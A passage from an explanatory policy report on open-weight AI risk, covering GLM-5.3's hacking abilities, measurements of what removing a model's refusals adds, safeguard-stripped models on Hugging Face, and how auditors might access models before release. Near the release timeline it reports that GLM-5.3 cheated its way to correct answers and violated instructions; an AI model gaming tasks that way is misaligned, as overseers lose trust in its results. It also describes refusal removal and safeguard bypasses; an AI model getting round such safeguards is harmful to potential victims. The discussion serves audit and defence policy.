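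These results soon became dated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Zhipu's own ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. The article argues that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. That is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is much better at this kind of work. In Anthropic's tests, as Blanco reports, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open model had done better in Irregular's tests.

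Closed models have also advanced. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, though its designers had not planted a way in. If the lag stays at about half a year, an open model could match this in 2027. AISI cautioned in its earlier analysis that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

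All these scores are for the weights as released, and further training can raise the scores. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled. Few outsiders have a developer's resources, but one who did could have started from the same public GLM-5.2 weights.

Defenders gain from these abilities too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

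### What removing the safeguards adds

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone strips out its refusals. The team works at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They tested five Llama 3 models and five Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" before and after removing its safeguards:

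effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is the value after removal minus the value before. The value is zero for a model that always refuses, however much it knows, and for one that always complies but gets every question wrong.

On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy on the WMDP benchmark, which is consistent with refusal training leaving the knowledge in place. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, so removing refusals from a larger model exposes more knowledge.

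The formula probably understates how fast the gap grows because it uses raw WMDP accuracy, which gives a model credit for guessing. The table shows what happens if removal raises compliance from 5% to 90% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model. These compliance rates are illustrative, and the accuracies are approximate figures from Dombrowski and colleagues.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
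|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Questions answered without guessing | 40% | 80% |
| Safety gap by the published formula | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Safety gap without credit for guessing | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The larger model's gap is about one and a half times the smaller model's under the published formula, and twice the smaller model's without the credit for guessing.

Before their safeguards were removed, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with more dangerous requests than the others. A developer who tested only the released versions could have concluded that a model with 405 billion parameters was no more dangerous than one with 1 billion.

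The measure has weaknesses that could make the gap look too large. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions and compliance on a separate set of dangerous ones. A model that does well on the first set may answer the second poorly, and nobody checked its answers to the dangerous questions against an expert's. One of the two methods for removing safeguards generally lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the other barely affected it. The experiments covered only two model families, and no models with tamper-resistant safeguards.

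How much removing a safeguard adds also depends on how much it was blocking. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's refusal test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests either. The safeguards blocked almost none of this kind of work, so the extra risk came from the release itself. Removal could matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the US models did but less often than other Chinese models.

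CAISI did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed, so it describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, which then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

### Misuse of modified models

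Modified open-weight models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Some makers advertised their models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. It took down one such model in October, but others remained.

These numbers measure availability, which is weaker evidence than use. People remove refusals from models for many reasons, including research and annoyance at refused harmless requests. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from distributing the modified models to everyone.

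Some models are also made for criminals. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes models built for offensive hacking that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and were meant to run on private machines. Sellers' offers don't show how well the models work or how many people bought them. The best-documented harm from modified open models is still the synthetic child abuse imagery made with image generators, which Casper and colleagues describe.

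Some attackers do not seem to need a modified model. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed AI models. They used the hijacked models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. They mainly gained computing power that someone else paid for, and Markovic does not report that they altered the models.

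None of these reports mentions an attacker using an activation decoder, an introspection adapter or another published audit tool, so they provide no direct evidence that such tools have contributed to real misuse. This is only weak reassurance, because someone investigating a break-in may see what a model did without being able to tell how the attacker prepared it.

### Why a new tool may add little

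An attacker will use the best method available, so a new tool adds something only if it works better than existing methods or can be used by people who couldn't use those. For removing refusals, existing methods already do nearly everything an attacker could want. Ordinary fine-tuning can raise compliance with harmful requests from under 5% to as much as 95%, and anyone who lacks the skill to do this can download a model whose refusals someone else has removed.

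Decoders add little to what an attacker already has, because they are better at revealing a theme than at supplying details, and an attacker usually knows the theme already. Introspection adapters also add little, since they did only about as well as the best prompt-only tool in the AuditBench tests.

Public tools also help people check developers' claims. When Dombrowski and colleagues published their toolkit in July 2025, they found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing them with the safeguards removed. Without such tests, neither the developer nor the public knows how much of a model's safety depends on its refusals, though an attacker can find out by removing them. Withholding the toolkit would have kept auditors from learning this for longer and made little difference to attackers, who already had the methods it contains.

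### When a tool could add more

One reason to worry about public audit tools is that they may lower the skill an attacker needs. The Dombrowski toolkit collects methods from earlier research, combines them with tests that measure the result, and automates part of the search for effective settings. The team wanted to reduce "the experimental burden for researchers", but anyone can use the toolkit. Such a package could help attackers even if every method in it was already public, because many people who can run a program can't reproduce a research paper.

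Even with a packaged tool, large models can be hard to alter. The toolkit could not strip the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on the team's own hardware, so the team wrote a separate procedure for it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is larger still. But once one person with the skill and equipment has altered a model, others can download the result. The number of people who can operate a tool is therefore a poor measure of how many benefit from it.

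Research on refusals is the closest precedent for an audit method spreading in this way. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, which is the kind of discovery auditors use weight access to make. Other people turned the finding into tools for removing refusals, and many of the modified models on Hugging Face came from that line of work. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host them. The history shows that a finding about a model's internals can become a widely used product within two years. But this doesn't show that decoders will follow the same path, since removing refusals gives users something they want immediately and reading activations mostly doesn't.

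A tool could add most where a safeguard resists the usual methods. Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 people who want to commit fraud, the developer has found a defence that withstands ordinary fine-tuning. Ten people would succeed without the model, 15 if the safeguard were permanent, and only 17 with existing methods. If someone then publishes a tool that defeats the safeguard, the number rises to 60. The tool accounts for 43 of the 50 successes beyond the original ten, compared with 2 of 52 in the earlier version of the example.

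Publishing audit tools may therefore become riskier as safeguards improve. The evidence comes mostly from models with weak protection, where there is little left for a new tool to bypass, so it doesn't show what would happen if a strongly protected model were released. Durable unlearning and tamper-resistant training are the methods most likely to provide that protection, if outside testers confirm that they work.

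The timing of publication would then also matter more. Warning the developer privately, as researchers do with flaws in ordinary software, would protect only the next release. Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare. Publishing before the model's release would let the developer fix the weakness or withhold the model.

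## Can auditors have the access without a public release?

Auditors must be able to examine a model before its release to warn the developer in time. It is technically possible for the developer to let them run almost every audit described so far without publishing the weights. The harder questions are who chooses the auditors, how long they get, and what they may publish afterwards.

### Running audits without copying the weights

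In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues compare the tests that each level of access permits. In their comparison, an auditor who can't copy the weights can still run every test that someone who holds them can. They suggest protecting the weights with physically secure research environments, legal agreements like those used for audits in other industries, and programming interfaces that run an auditor's requests remotely.

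With remote access, the auditor sends a program, the developer's computers run it, and the auditor receives the results. The program could also send out the weights, so someone has to limit how much data leaves. At 100 megabytes a day, for example, copying the roughly 61-gigabyte gpt-oss-120b file would take about 610 days. But under the same limit, the auditor could take away the activations for only about a page of text a day, because the model's 36 lists of 2,880 numbers, at two bytes per number, come to about 0.2 megabytes for each word fragment. Decoders would therefore have to run inside the secure environment, on computers that the developer or a research service pays for.

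Private access can also allow audits that a public release doesn't. Some tests need "outside-the-box" access, Casper and colleagues' term for access to training data, code and the developer's own test results. Activation patching, Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter and the missing test of Kimi K3.1 Pro all depend on training data or other versions of the model, which don't come with the downloaded weights.

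A monitored fine-tuning service permits much less. A customer can check whether training on a few correct answers brings back a hidden ability, or whether training on harmless text revives unlearned knowledge, but usually can't read the activations. The provider's screening may also reject the examples that an auditor of dangerous knowledge most needs, unless the provider grants an exemption. The screening doesn't stop every attacker, either. Casper and colleagues (2026) note that several of the tampering attacks they cite worked through such services.

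In a staged release, the developer offers partial access first and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues say the purpose is to let the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plans while it still can.

| Arrangement | Audits it permits | Who chooses the auditors | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure access without copying | Fine-tuning, adapters, reading and changing activations | The developer, unless a law or contract says otherwise | Secure computing, supervision, results that others can't easily repeat |
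| Monitored fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning on data the provider accepts | The provider, through its customer terms | Activations stay hidden, and the provider can close the service |
| Staged release | Whatever the early partners may do, then everything | The developer at first, then nobody | A delay, followed by a step nobody can reverse |
| Immediate public release | Every test that needs only the weights | Nobody | Attackers get the same access on the same day |

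### Few rules give auditors a right to look

When Casper and colleagues surveyed audits of closed models in January 2024, developers did most of the testing themselves and disclosed methods and results selectively. Some developers invited outside auditors but set the terms of the audits.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers of certain large models to share their test results with the federal government. Seeing a developer's results is a weaker check than running new tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. When Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in July 2025, the United States had voluntary guidelines from NIST but no enforceable framework for open-weight models. China's rules covered both open and closed models but concentrated on matters such as content control.

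The European Union had just published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code advises all developers of general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. It encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model, because these models are hard to monitor afterwards. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had reportedly committed to the code. But the code is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to demand access from a developer who hasn't signed.

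Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. One company could judge a model too dangerous for open release while another published a similar one after little testing. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Private audits can't make up for the missing standard if only cautious developers agree to them.

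### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. The article does not say whether these partners could fine-tune the model or read its activations, and what they could have found depends largely on whether they could.

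Zhipu held back only the weights from everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the public could already use the model through subscriptions and a paid API. Offering hosted access before the weights is sensible because a developer can monitor a hosted model.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying open weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as calling this a sign that risk management there was becoming more sophisticated.

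Zhipu published the weights on August 28. The most informative outside tests appeared after that.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Zhipu announces the model and gives partners access | 14 before |
| August 28 | Zhipu publishes the weights | 0 |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment | 20 after |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its tests of the safeguards | 32 after |
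| October 30 | Help Net Security reports on Irregular's tests | 63 after |

CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking. At Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed its safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found the model had also violated instructions.

Little public evidence shows what Zhipu learned during the two-week delay. Zhipu said it had added a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, but the model card gives only capability scores and no results from that evaluation. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, but finds it notable that a company known for fast releases delayed one at all.

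Zhipu said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so the screening and monitoring applied only to Zhipu's own service. Anthropic's results suggest that the published model remained easy to misuse, whatever the partners reported, though Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in such findings.

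Two weeks is also short compared with the time outside testers usually take. CAISI completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after that model's release. Suppose that auditors take 30 days on average to find a certain weakness and are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/30)

which is 37% for two weeks and 86% for 60 days. The right length depends on the weakness, but a deadline fixed in advance ends the search whether or not the auditors have finished. Early access for outsiders is clearly possible, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public.

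Delaying a model's release can help defenders even if it doesn't improve the model. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Those defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 became public. Zhipu says its own models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects. But few organizations can repair much software in two weeks.

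Zhipu kept one form of vetting after the release. The licence requires a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass Zhipu's security review before it sells access to GLM-5.3 as a service, and Zhipu decides what the review covers. The clause applies to a few large, easily identified companies. Everyone else can download and modify the model without a review, and Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over what they did with it.

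### The reply from supporters of openness

People who favour openness object that vetted access lets the developer decide who may examine the model. GLM-5.3 is a good example because the most critical public evidence about it came from an American competitor and an American government agency, and its Chinese developer had little commercial reason to give either of them access. Both could examine the model without the developer's permission once the weights were public.

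A developer that controls access may also gain control over publication. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested how well eight models resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, lets developers decline publication under certain conditions. All eight models were open-weight, so a developer could decline only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

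Vetted access can also shut out small groups. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 kinds of attack on five open-weight models from different developers, recording activations in every layer. To run the same study on closed models, the two university teams would have had to persuade five companies to grant the same access on compatible terms. Much of the research on decoders also came from universities that worked with public weights.

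But publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that small groups can use them. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes in full and 217 gigabytes in its most compressed form, which loses a good deal of quality. Hugging Face lists about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month but only three fine-tuned versions. Some people surely keep their versions private, but fine-tuning a model of this size is beyond most academic budgets. A secure research service that supplied the computers could give some of these groups more access than a download does.

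The objection about reproducibility is harder to answer. If only one team may examine a model, nobody else can check whether that team chose a weak method. Maple and colleagues keep the prompts, replies and scoring records so that authorized reviewers can later check them for mistakes. But reviewers would need the model itself to try a different method, and the developer may have withdrawn it by then.

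A partial answer is to separate research on audit methods from audits of a particular model. Researchers can develop and replicate methods on models whose weights are already public, then apply them privately to a new one. Other teams used open models to test and criticize Anthropic's NLAs without access to Claude. This weakens the argument that audit research needs the weights of every new leading model, but it doesn't help someone who suspects a fault in one of those models and is refused access by the developer.

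Vetting also works badly for needs that nobody foresaw. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because, as Axios reports, the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. A vetting scheme could approve defenders before an emergency, but only those someone had thought to include.

An outside body could choose the auditors and let them publish without the developer's consent. That would answer the objection about control, but it would answer the one about small groups only if someone also paid for their computing. Neither the GLM-5.3 partnership nor the voluntary audits that Casper and colleagues reviewed worked this way.

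### What to publish about an audit tool

Researchers who build an audit tool face a similar choice about how much to release. They can release everything, as the activation oracle and NLA developers largely did, publish only the overall results, or decide separately whether to publish each finding.

The case for full release is strongest for tools that detect attacks, because an attacker who copied one could use it only to detect attacks, whereas a copied extraction tool could recover knowledge from a model. Guo and colleagues built a detector that examines a model's activations for signs of an attack in progress. It caught 81.1% of attacks of kinds it had not trained on, and wrongly flagged 0.70% of normal requests. They treat its design as public knowledge, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. However, they tested it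 only against attackers who made no attempt to evade it, so their results don't yet show that it would stop an attacker who knows its design.

Other recent papers, such as Torrielli and colleagues' on NLAs and Shenoy and colleagues' on introspection adapters, discuss misuse briefly. The people who assessed the risk were the ones who wanted to publish, and asking users to behave well doesn't stop someone with bad intentions.

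MLCommons has a more detailed procedure. Maple and colleagues consider how severe a weakness is, whether it carries over to other models, how easily someone could exploit it at scale, and whether the developer can patch it. They also ask whether a publication only reports that the weakness exists or makes it much easier to exploit. They treat publication as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one.

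They published an overall grade for each model and the average share of unsafe replies, which rose from 11.08% with ordinary prompts to 18.65% under attack. They withheld the attack prompts, the templates, the code, and the names of the individual attacks. Authorized auditors and researchers can see this material under controlled conditions, and one member organization has reviewed the attacks.

Maple and colleagues consider more than severity when deciding how much to publish. For weapons of mass destruction, where attackers often lack specialist knowledge, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, the one category whose content has no lawful use, child-safety experts told them that separate results for each model would help the organizations that respond to such abuse, and they plan to publish those in future.

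They held the separate results back this time because they could not yet calculate reliable margins of error. The benchmark has only 24 basic prompts for each kind of hazard. If a model failed on 6 of 24 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate would run from about 12% to 45%, and mistakes by the automated evaluator would add to that uncertainty. Publishing such an uncertain result could unfairly damage a developer's reputation while still pointing attackers towards a model.

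Withholding the prompts is also meant to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, instead requires researchers who submit attacks to release them openly, so that others can reproduce their results.

The MLCommons benchmark covers only prompts, not attacks that alter weights or read activations. Its rules were therefore not written for audit tools, but they can serve as a precedent. They would favour publishing an introspection adapter, which gives an attacker little, and being more cautious with a method that defeats a tamper-resistant safeguard on a capable public model. For such a method, researchers could announce that the safeguard had failed and how much ability returned, but give the working details only to vetted reviewers.

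Other developers need the withheld details to test their own defences. TamperBench exposed weak defences by running the same attacks on many models, which is possible only if researchers share attacks. A published paper may also explain a method well enough for a skilled reader to rebuild it, in which case withholding the code mostly stops less skilled readers.

### Why "patch first" fails for downloaded weights

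Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its developer privately, wait for a patch, and publish after users have had time to install it. With an open-weight model, however, an attacker can keep the old version. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model and ten of them intend to misuse it. If the developer issues a corrected version and the other 990 install it, 99% of users have the patch, but the ten can still do everything they could before. Maple and colleagues emphasize this problem, noting that open-weight models "cannot be centrally patched".

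A private warning can still protect the next release. It can also help the many people who use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can replace the faulty version for all their customers.

When no patch can help, researchers could wait to publish until a better open model makes the old one less attractive to attackers. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 just over ten weeks after GLM-5.2, so a weakness specific to GLM-5.2 would soon have become much less useful to attackers. If a method works on both models, waiting would mainly give more people time to discover it independently.
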